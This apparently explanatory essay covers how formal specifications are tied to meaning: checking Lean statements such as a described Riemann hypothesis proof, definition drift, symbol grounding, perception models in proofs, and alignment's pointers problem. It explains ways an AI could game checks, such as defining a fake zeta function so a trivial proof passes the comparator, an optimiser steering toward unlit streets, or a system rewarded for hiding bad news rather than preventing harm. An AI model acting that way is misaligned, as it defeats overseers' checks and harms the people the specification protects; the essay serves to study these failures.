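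An AI that writes both files can get around comparator without breaking any of its rules. Suppose someone asks it to state and prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the challenge, it defines its own `riemannZeta` function that returns 1 for every input, then copies Mathlib's statement word for word. This function has no zeros, so it is trivially true that all its zeros have real part 1/2. The solution repeats the definition and adds a short proof. The statements match, the axioms are standard and the kernel accepts the proof. A reader would spot the false definition in a short file, but might miss it among thousands of lines of definitions. The remedy is for a person to write or read the challenge, and to keep that job small by importing only a library that experts have already checked.

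A similar trick works if a trusted challenge leaves a definition open for the solution to fill in. In an example from Lean's documentation, the challenge is to supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". Supplying the Riemann hypothesis itself also meets the requirement. According to the documentation, a person or another verifier should therefore inspect every such answer.

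### The certification of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read in a day. But a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct, using four criteria from Buzzard's post.

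The communities could quickly settle whether the statement was the right one because Alpöge had proved the one-line statement already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement well before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it carefully. As long as the proof used the real Mathlib, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof.

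To check this, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) compares 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files that Mathlib depends on with the official copies. They matched byte for byte. Sutherland published the log within hours of the announcement, and it shows how the remaining checks relate to each other.

The challenge file imported only Mathlib and stated five theorems, each with `sorry` in place of a proof. They included the Riemann hypothesis and the analogous claim for a larger family called Dirichlet L-functions. The exported challenge took up 351 megabytes, and the exported solution 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland's hash of the exported challenge matched one that a separate project had published, so both were testing the proof against the same statements.

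Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then compared the challenge with the solution. Con-leche does the same matching as comparator but with independently written code. It accepted 51,692 declarations in the challenge and confirmed all five theorems. When Sutherland last updated the log that evening, comparator had passed the proof on the statements and axioms but was still running the much slower kernel checks. The next day, the communities reported that both tools had confirmed Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's.

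Sutherland found that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Several kernels then checked the proof. Nanoda accepted it after about 28 minutes and con-leche after just over 3 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, worked through the files one at a time and accepted all 175,187, although five first hit its default step limit. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

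Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Claude also wrote con-leche. If con-leche had been the only checker, an error shared by Claude's proof and Claude's checker would have been a real worry. But con-leche comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false proof, and nanoda and Lean's own kernel reached the same verdict. That formal proof is about checking proofs, so comparator's agreement is more important evidence that the statements match.

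All this shows that Alpöge proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, but not that Mathlib's version is right. The main evidence that it is right is that experts have read it. As a further test, Sutherland checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

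One well-known equivalent, which Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002, shows how such a test works. For every whole number n ≥ 1, let σ(n) be the sum of its divisors and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function or complex numbers, so a reader can check a Lean version of it against the printed one in minutes. If Lean accepts a proof of this inequality that starts from Alpöge's theorem, then the Riemann hypothesis is true by Lagarias's result, even if Mathlib's definition of zeta contains an unnoticed mistake. The reader has to trust only a short statement and a published theorem instead of a long chain of definitions.

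The proof of the inequality is what counts, not a Lean proof that the two statements are equivalent. Once both statements are proved, their equivalence is trivial, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. We learn about the definitions from an equivalence only if we prove it without using the truth of either statement.

### Replacing one definition with another

As a library grows, people replace handwritten definitions with the library's. This happened to an exercise about perfect sets in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate theorems that Zhangir Azerbayev and colleagues published in 2023 for testing AI systems. A set is perfect if it is closed (it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to) and has no isolated points. The interval from 0 to 1 is perfect, but {0} is not, because its only point is isolated. ProofNet first spelled out this condition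 by hand, and a later version used Mathlib's predicate `Perfect` instead.

The later version is easier to read, and it would be natural to assume that it means the same. But a small slip in a hand-written definition can make a large difference here. Textbooks often describe a perfect set as one that equals the set of its limit points, and Mathlib has two notions that someone might use for "limit point":

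- A point x is a cluster point of a set if every neighbourhood of x contains a point of the set, which may be x itself.
- It is an accumulation point if every neighbourhood of x contains a point of the set other than x.

Every closed set equals the set of its cluster points, so a hand-written definition of "perfect set" that uses cluster points only requires the set to be closed. It accepts {0}, even though 0 is an isolated point. `Perfect` uses accumulation points and rejects {0}. If an exercise switches from the hand-written definition to `Perfect`, it becomes harder under the same name, and an AI system's scores on the two versions are not comparable.

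To make the replacement safe, someone has to prove that a set satisfies the hand-written definition if and only if it satisfies `Perfect`. If the hand-written definition is "closed, and every point is an accumulation point", the proof is short, because `Perfect` unfolds to the same condition. If it uses "cluster point" instead, no proof exists, and attempting one leads to the counterexample {0}. The definitions may also disagree on the empty set, which is perfect in Mathlib but not for authors who require a perfect set to have at least one point.

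The equivalence proof is worth keeping after the switch because it will usually stop compiling if a future version of Mathlib changes `Perfect`, and someone will have to find out why. This lets a project upgrade its library without losing track of what its terms mean, which pinning alone doesn't do. However, the proof only detects changes that affect one definition and not the other. Both use Mathlib's notion of a closed set, so if that changed, both definitions would change and the proof could still compile.

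The two Lean versions of the Riemann hypothesis are a harder case of the same kind. Gomes and Kontorovich's version applies to complex numbers whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, and requires that if eta is 0 at such a number, its real part is 1/2. Eta and zeta are related by

η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s)

The factor in brackets is 0 only at certain points with real part 1, so eta and zeta have the same zeros where the real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If the definition had included real part 1, it would have been false, because eta has zeros there that zeta does not have. Mathlib's version covers the whole complex plane, so proving the two equivalent also requires a proof that zeta has only the trivial zeros outside the strip. Part of that proof is a theorem that Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896. Comparing the two texts, by hash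 or with comparator, could not have shown that they agree.

### A name fixed to the wrong thing

Every method so far could also be applied to the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A project could pin the library that the statement uses, compute the statement's hash and put the statement in a challenge file, and it would still be false. That mistake would eventually come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak can go unnoticed because the proof succeeds.

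The formal statement can also be a valid theorem other than the one in the paper's title. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports in his Xena post that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with a checked Lean proof could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture.

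In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, experts have already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and an AI has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, an AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, and preserve its meaning. Compiling in Lean is enough to confirm success at the first task but not the second, because an AI can change the meaning of a passage to get it to compile. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, but it means that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The Riemann hypothesis proof is an example of the first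 task, so matching its statement to Mathlib's was enough.

Most specifications have no equivalent of Mathlib's one-line statement, which has had years of expert attention. A company can store a hash of its approved supplier list and use it to detect any later edit. But if the list already included a fraudulent firm when the company hashed it, a rule that checks payments against the list will still approve payments to that firm. The hash also won't change if an honest supplier comes under new ownership, because it covers the list entry and not the company.

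## Tying a name to something observable in the world

Pinning, hashing and comparing definitions connect one text to another. That was enough for the Riemann hypothesis, which is about objects that mathematicians define. But a rule that a car must brake for pedestrians is about people on a road, so at some point its words must connect to something other than text.

### Words explained by other words

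The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to an actual horse or stone. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know about languages and the world, as cryptologists sometimes do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought someone with no first language could not, even with every Chinese book ever written.

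Language models have learned a great deal from text since then, and people disagree about whether they understand it. Writing a specification doesn't require settling that dispute. Harnad noted that an automated dictionary works perfectly well without grounded symbols because its readers supply the meaning. A checker has to decide without a reader's help. To apply the word "pedestrian", it needs a procedure that gives a yes or no answer about what is on the road, but it doesn't need to understand the word.

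Harnad's solution starts with a few words that a person or machine learns, through examples and corrections, to apply directly to what it perceives. It can then learn other words from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra the first time they see one. Errors in the first words carry over to the words defined from them. If a horse detector accepts donkeys, a donkey with painted stripes will count as a zebra, and studying the definition of "zebra" won't reveal the fault.

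Few words need to be tied directly to something observable, because the rest can be learned from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others. A set is sufficient exactly when every circle of definitions contains at least one of its words. If a circle contains none, the reader can't learn any word in it, because each definition uses another unknown word from the circle. If every circle contains one, then as long as unknown words remain, at least one of them has a definition that uses only known words, so the reader can learn them all one by one.

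In the Cambridge learner's dictionary, 373 of the 25,132 words were enough to define all the others. For the much larger Merriam-Webster, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found a set of 1,396 out of 91,388, which they believe is close to the minimum. Both sets are about 1.5% of the dictionary's words. These figures are approximate because the analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order.

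Most formal languages reject circular definitions, so the only words in a specification that need to be tied to something observable are the ones it doesn't define. A braking rule might define "hazard", "stopping distance" and "safe speed" and still depend on only three inputs: the car's speed, the distance to an object, and whether the object is a pedestrian. Engineers can measure speed and distance with known margins of error, but determining whether an object is a pedestrian is much harder.

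### Fixing a name by description or by sample

An author can tie a word to the world by describing what it applies to. Suppose a vault may accept only gold bars, and its rules describe gold as a yellow metal with a density of about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. A machine can immediately test every bar against this description, but a gold-plated tungsten bar would pass because tungsten has almost the same density as gold. Accepting that bar isn't an error if the description is all that "gold" means, as with the railway's sensor rule for late trains.

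The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, that people fix the reference of ordinary words for natural substances and species with samples rather than descriptions. Gold is whatever substance the samples, or at least almost all of them, consist of. Immanuel Kant had treated being a yellow metal as part of the concept of gold. Kripke replied that if strange air around the mines had made a blue metal look yellow all along, the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Conversely, fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance. Because only almost all of the samples have to be gold, people can discover later that some were fool's gold and throw them out.

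Hilary Putnam developed the same idea with a thought experiment. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from water. Someone from Earth would have called it water, but they would have been mistaken, because they used the word for the liquid on Earth. If a speaker explains the word by pointing at a glass, the rule is:

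In any possible situation, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what is actually in this glass.

The vault's staff could adopt a rule of this kind by keeping some reference bars and accepting only bars of the same metal. The plated tungsten bar would then break the rule from the day it arrived, even if it passed all their tests. When someone later drills into it, the staff learn that their tests were too weak.

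The disadvantage of a sample is that a checker can't use it alone. The checker also needs a test for whether something is the same metal, and that test is another description. But people treat this description as evidence rather than as the definition, so they can replace it when a better test comes along. Someone else can also do the testing. Putnam pointed out that most people who buy gold rings can't identify gold and depend on experts who can. A specification can rely on experts too, by requiring an assayer's certificate, although the checker then examines the certificate and not the metal.

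People can point at a liquid long before they know what makes another liquid the same kind, so a name tied to a sample leaves its boundary to be discovered later. *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (Putnam, 1975) added that further research might reverse even the most certain-looking answer. Some questions need a decision as well as research. In the 1930s, chemists isolated heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Suppose a laboratory already had a rule to give its animals only water. Heavy water is water by most chemical standards, but mice die if they drink almost nothing else. Experiments can establish how the two liquids differ, but someone has to decide which differences matter for the rule. Kripke accepted that "gold" is vague to the extent that "same kind" is vague.

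The philosopher Peter Geach argued that pointing is also ambiguous. Someone who points at a glass of water could mean water, liquids or drinks in general. Whoever defines a term by pointing therefore has to say which kind of sameness counts, and what to do if the sample is faulty. In Putnam's example, the glass turns out to contain gin, and the speaker would withdraw the definition.

"Pedestrian" fits this theory less well than "gold" does. Pedestrians have no hidden structure that distinguishes them from cyclists, so no laboratory test can determine whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. Samples can settle the clear cases, but someone has to decide borderline cases like this one.

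### Perception models as predicates

Nobody has managed to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so developers train neural networks on labelled pictures. The labelled pictures provide samples of what the word refers to, but training produces a fixed rule for sorting pictures, which amounts to a description that nobody can read. The network can misidentify pedestrians, just as someone in 1750, before water's chemical composition was known, could mistake another clear liquid for water.

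*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes putting such a network directly into the specification. One network, f, takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs a steering command such as "accelerate" or "decelerate". A second network, g, answers yes or no to whether the picture contains a stop sign. The requirement to slow down at stop signs then becomes:

For every picture x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

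Here g acts as a predicate, a function that is true or false of each picture. The proposal recommends training g and f on different data to avoid systematic errors. If neither network's training data included snow-covered stop signs, both networks might miss one. Then g(x) = yes would be false, and the car could drive past the sign without violating the specification. Using different data helps only if the two datasets don't share the same gap.

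### From a sentence to a verifier's query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, automate more of the process. Verifiers for neural networks normally accept only numerical constraints on inputs and outputs. Their system starts from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", together with a particular picture, and then works as follows:

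1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude".
2. A perception model, Grounding DINO, finds the object and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A generator writes the formal query, which requires that N(x′) = N(x) for every picture x′ that results from masking the box in the original picture x. N is the bird classifier.
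5. An ordinary verifier proves that the query holds or finds a counterexample.

Elboher and colleagues tested the language and perception models on a collection of bird photographs and a table of German credit records. The language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in the credit data was trivial because "age" is always the same column, and the system succeeded every time. On the photographs, however, Grounding DINO located the right region in only 55% of cases with low confidence thresholds, and in 23% or 38% with high ones, depending on how the language model described the object.

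At least one of the four settings was right in 83% of cases, which Elboher and colleagues take as a sign of the system's potential. But the system can only reach that figure if someone picks out the correct box each time. A user can do that for one photograph of a bird, but not for every frame from a moving car. The researchers also describe a version for sound recordings but did not fully implement it.

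They say the system makes verifiers easier to use "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". This is true of the last step, since the verifier is as reliable as before about the query it receives. But if the box meant for the beak is around the tail, the verifier proves something about the tail. Even a well-placed box is a rectangle, so it usually contains some feathers and sky too. The query is then too strong, because it also requires the classifier to cope with losing those.

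The query can also fail to match the request even when the box is perfect. The user asked for the bird to be classified correctly, but the query requires only that the classification stay the same when the beak is hidden. The classifier in the experiment is right about 75% of the time. For a picture it gets wrong, a successful proof would show that it gives the same wrong answer with the beak hidden. In another example, the paper translates "younger than 50" as an age of at most 50, which includes applicants who are exactly 50.

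### What a missed pedestrian does to a proof

Suppose engineers prove that a car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians. The proof gives a lower bound on how often the car brakes for people:

P(brakes | pedestrian) ≥ P(detector reports | pedestrian) = 0.99

In 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the detector misses about 100. The theorem requires nothing of the car in those encounters, though the car might still brake for another reason, such as a red light. A faster verifier or a second proof kernel would not reduce the misses, because they come from the detector.

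A camera takes many pictures of the same person, but a detector's misses in those pictures aren't independent. If they were, a detector that missed 1% of pictures would miss ten in a row with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. The real probability is higher because a detector that fails to recognise someone in a dark coat in one frame will probably fail in the next frame too.

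The average can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 9,000 of the encounters happen by day, with a miss rate of 0.2%, and 1,000 at night, with a miss rate of 8.2%. The detector misses 18 people by day and 82 at night, or 100 in total. A car with the same detector and proof that drives only at night would miss 820 people in 10,000 encounters.

An optimiser can move a car toward conditions where the detector misses more people, even if nobody intends it. Braking takes time, so a system that learns to finish journeys quickly, with a penalty for ignoring the detector's reports, does better where the detector reports fewer people. It might learn to choose unlit streets. If half of its encounters then happen in the dark, misses rise from 100 to 420. The 1% miss rate describes encounters that nobody selected. If someone finds pictures that fool the detector and shows the car only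 those, the miss rate is 100%.

### Putting limits on the detector's errors

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes three kinds of methods for including perception in a proof about a whole system. The most direct is to verify the perception network itself, together with a mathematical or learned model of the sensor. This works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model, especially in bad weather. The second is to specify a contract for the network, and the third is to replace the network with a probabilistic model of its errors.

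*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts. A contract allows every output that the perception system would give in some part of the environment, and possibly others. Engineers then prove that the whole system is safe for any output the contract allows. For example, suppose a contract limits the error in the camera's estimate of a car's distance from the centre of its lane to 20 centimetres. If the controller keeps the estimate below 50 centimetres, the true distance is below 70. A car with 90 centimetres of room therefore stays in its lane, however complicated the perception network is.

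If fog increases the error to 50 centimetres, the true distance could reach a metre, and the car could leave its lane. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false. Researchers have used data to build contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, so they also need evidence that the data cover the conditions the systems will meet.

When engineers can't set a strict limit on a perception model's error, they may be able to set a statistical one. In conformal prediction, they collect cases where they know the true answer, measure the model's error in each, and choose a limit that, say, 95% of the errors stay below. The error in a new case of the same kind then has about a 95% probability of staying within the limit. Geng and Waite (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, observe that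 perception error varies significantly with the system's state, and they calculate limits that depend on it. These limits handle the difference between day and night in the pedestrian example better than an average does. But the method still assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and an optimiser that favours unlit streets changes which cases come up.

### Grounding as correlation

One way to test whether a symbol refers to a particular quantity is to treat grounding as a correlation. The symbol is well grounded if it remains reliable evidence about that quantity across a wide variety of environments.

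Suppose a meteorologist wants to know the temperature of a room that has a digital thermometer. Under normal conditions, the thermometer's reading and the meteorologist's estimate both match the true temperature. If someone moves the thermometer into direct sunlight or a fridge, its reading no longer matches the room. The meteorologist would notice and move it back, correct for the error, or find another instrument, so the estimate would still match. By this test, the meteorologist's estimate refers to the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading doesn't, even though the two can't be told apart under normal conditions.

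Testing a pedestrian detector this way means looking for conditions that separate pedestrians from what usually appears with them. If almost everyone in the training pictures is on a crossing, a detector could rely on the painted stripes and still score well. A similar problem contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians away from crossings. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

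A language model's use of a word can correlate with other words instead of with the world. For example, a model trained on many diaries may predict very well that people who mention snow also mention cold. Its use of "temperature" then closely tracks what people write, so if they habitually exaggerate the cold, its output will reproduce the exaggeration.

The test fails when the meteorologist is lazy. Off duty, the meteorologist guesses the temperature without looking at any instrument and is often wrong. The estimates no longer correlate with the temperature, but the meteorologist understands temperature as well as before. One repair is to ask whether the estimate would match the temperature if the meteorologist cared about getting it right. Another is to examine the meteorologist's model of temperature instead of the estimate. Someone who can explain what sunlight does to a thermometer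 has a good model, even if they don't bother to use it.

For a specification, the original test is usually the right one, because a guarantee depends on what the detector reports, not on what it is capable of reporting. The repairs help show why a detector fails. If an AI model that classifies camera images hasn't learned that people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians, it needs better examples or instructions. More examples may not help if the model has learned this but applies it inconsistently.

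Someone also has to decide which environments to try and which mistakes to forgive. If a trusted colleague lies to the meteorologist about the heating, a wrong estimate could come from poor understanding or just from misplaced trust. Every version of the test also requires an independent way to find out the true answer. A person can check for pedestrians by watching the recording, but no such check exists for a quantity that nobody can observe, such as trust.

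## When the word refers to something nobody observes

Trust and happiness are latent variables, as are many of the things people most want an AI system to protect.

### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why such words are hard to tie to anything in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). The argument has four premises:

1. People care about parts of the world they will never see. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out.
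2. They think about the world through a model made mostly of latent variables. It contains people, trees and cars, not patterns of light on the retina, and sense data do not settle what those variables are. Two smiling faces can look the same when only one of the people is happy.
3. They want the variables to have good values in fact. If an AI tricks someone into believing that the friend is happy, the friend is no better off.
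4. A variable in a person's model may match nothing in an AI's model or in physics. Some people want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy.

People want something to be true of the world itself, but can express it only in terms of a model that may not fit the world. The pointers problem is to work out what the variables in one model correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means.

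A criterion based only on observations avoids the problem, but it rewards the appearance of the thing. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks the person to rank those worlds. If a genocide is taking place in an obscure country but the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as high as one without a genocide. If the pictures include mass graves, usually in news photographs, the person ranks the world low. The AI concludes that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

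This can favour the worse policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a peace mission would cut the chance of a genocide from 10% to 4%, and half of all genocides reach the news. People would then see a genocide in 2% of worlds. A ban on foreign journalists would leave the chance at 10% but let only a tenth of genocides reach the news, so people would see a genocide in 1% of worlds. An AI that learned from the rankings would choose the ban, although genocide is two and a half times as likely under the ban as under the peace mission.

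Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would expose the ban. But this works only if they can predict what each action will do, and some actions may be missing from their model of the world, as genetic engineering would have been from a premodern thinker's. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices show only how much they value the things those choices affect, and the missing friend isn't one of them.

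### Three objections

Some readers of Wentworth's post objected that an advanced AI will understand what people mean, so plain English is enough to point to that meaning. Language models have made this objection much stronger since 2020, because they usually interpret everyday requests correctly. Wentworth replied that the AI's understanding has to be connected to its goal. Suppose developers train an AI to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design whose side effects become apparent only after the button is pressed. A language model could instead judge whether the person got what they wanted, but it would be a predicate with its own errors, like the network that recognises stop signs.

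Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses a harder case to answer another objection, that nobody needs to make ghosts happy if there are none. It describes a person who explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of keeping ancestral ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep all the rules, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or keep only those they would have valued anyway. An AI might be able to predict which they would do, but the person may not trust their first reaction and may want to think it through before anyone acts on it.

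A commenter on Demski's post doubted that this happens much, because most of a person's values don't depend on any one variable. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting their family. That is probably right about ghosts, but Demski also gives an example that involves nothing supernatural. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI with a detailed model of those problems might have no variable for depression, and it would still have to help people who want to be rid of it. It shouldn't just convince them that they are cured, and if it adopted their cruder model, it would lose the knowledge that made it useful.

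Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever model people believe tracks the thing they care about, even if they don't understand the model. For example, a patient can reasonably trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own. This resembles the test that compared a meteorologist with a thermometer, but it relies on people's beliefs about the correlation instead of an independent measurement. Those beliefs can be wrong, and an AI might be able to influence them. Demski treats manipulation as a further problem that remains even after an AI and a person share concepts.

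### A goal stated in atoms

The same difficulty can arise inside one system when its model of the world improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model whose basic objects may not include atoms, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains.

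The Alignment Forum's *Diamond maximizer* describes a thought experiment about the same problem. The task is to write a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it had unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, so if the task is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the reason.

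LessWrong's *Ontology identification* explains why it is still hard to specify a concept like "diamond" for an AI. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every program that could be producing its sensory input and gives simpler programs more weight. One of these programs may contain an accurate model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The programmers know the meaning of only the predicted input, such as the picture from a webcam. If they reward pictures of diamonds, AIXI will put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

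The programmers could instead restrict the agent to universes made of indivisible classical atoms, in which carbon is object type 6. The goal is then to maximise the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four others, which has a definite meaning in every universe the agent can consider. But the real universe isn't one of them, because real atoms have parts that obey quantum mechanics. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It places no value on the diamonds in our world, and it's hard to predict what it would do to them.

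Hashing or pinning the definition of "diamond" would not have prevented this, because the definition stayed the same and turned out to refer to nothing.

A chemist in the agent's position would redefine carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus. No one has a general formula that makes an agent do this, and the new definition requires choices that the old one didn't. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and an author who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have said whether to count it as carbon. The answer matters little for diamonds, but a similar question matters much more when people learn that minds have parts and ask how far "person" covers a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it defines programmers in terms of classical atoms too, it can't find them either.

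### Translating the goal into the new model

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a goal over from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

A map φ translates each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over states t of the old one. The new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it translates into:

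U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t)

To find a good φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from the old model to the new one and requires that each model can simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there, and translates the result back, it should get about the same result as applying the action in the new model, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. Both models should also predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀. A search program looks for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch.

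De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

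The same map gives a stranger result if the agent's original goal was to stand one step short of the right-hand end. The fourth position then gets a utility of 1 and the middle one gets 0.496. The second value follows from how the map divides the middle position, not from anyone's decision that this position was worth half as much.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and its search can get stuck on a poor map, as it did in several of the ten runs.

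De Blanc's method has a deeper limit for latent variables, because it requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. Suppose the old model has one state in which the missing friend is happy and another in which the friend is unhappy, and the agent can neither affect nor observe which is actual. Swapping the two states changes none of the old model's tables. So for every φ that maps "happy" correctly, there is another with the same mismatch that reverses happy and unhappy, and the search could return either one.

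### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept also appears in another agent's model, whatever the rest of that model looks like, rather than how to translate between two particular models.

Take a tank of water that is equally likely to be at 18 or 22 degrees, with a thermometer at each end. Each thermometer shows the true temperature, one degree too little or one degree too much, with equal probability, and their errors are independent. Call the readings X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

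- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, one reading carries no further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either reading alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature meets both conditions. Once it is known, the readings differ only by their independent errors, and either reading is enough to determine it, since 17 to 19 implies 18 degrees and 21 to 23 implies 22. The first thermometer's reading, as a latent variable, meets only the mediation condition. If the second thermometer shows 17, the first could show 17, 18 or 19.

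Suppose another agent predicts the readings equally well but, instead of a variable for temperature, has some other variable M that fully accounts for the connection between the two thermometers. M must still determine the temperature. If some value of M left both temperatures possible, the first thermometer could show between 17 and 19 while the second showed between 21 and 23, because the readings are independent given M. That never happens, so the agent's predictions would be wrong, contrary to what we supposed.

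Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general, and also prove that no weaker conditions would give the same guarantee. The redundancy condition is necessary because the other agent can choose either X₁ or X₂ as its variable M. A concept that the agent can always recover must therefore be recoverable from either one alone.

The theorem assumes that the agents divide what they observe into the same parts, that they make the same predictions about those parts, and that each agent's latent variables explain all the dependence between the parts. They can disagree about everything else. A LessWrong comment on *Natural Latents* points out that for the guarantee to hold in one direction, it's enough for the AI's variable to meet the mediation condition and the person's to meet the redundancy condition.

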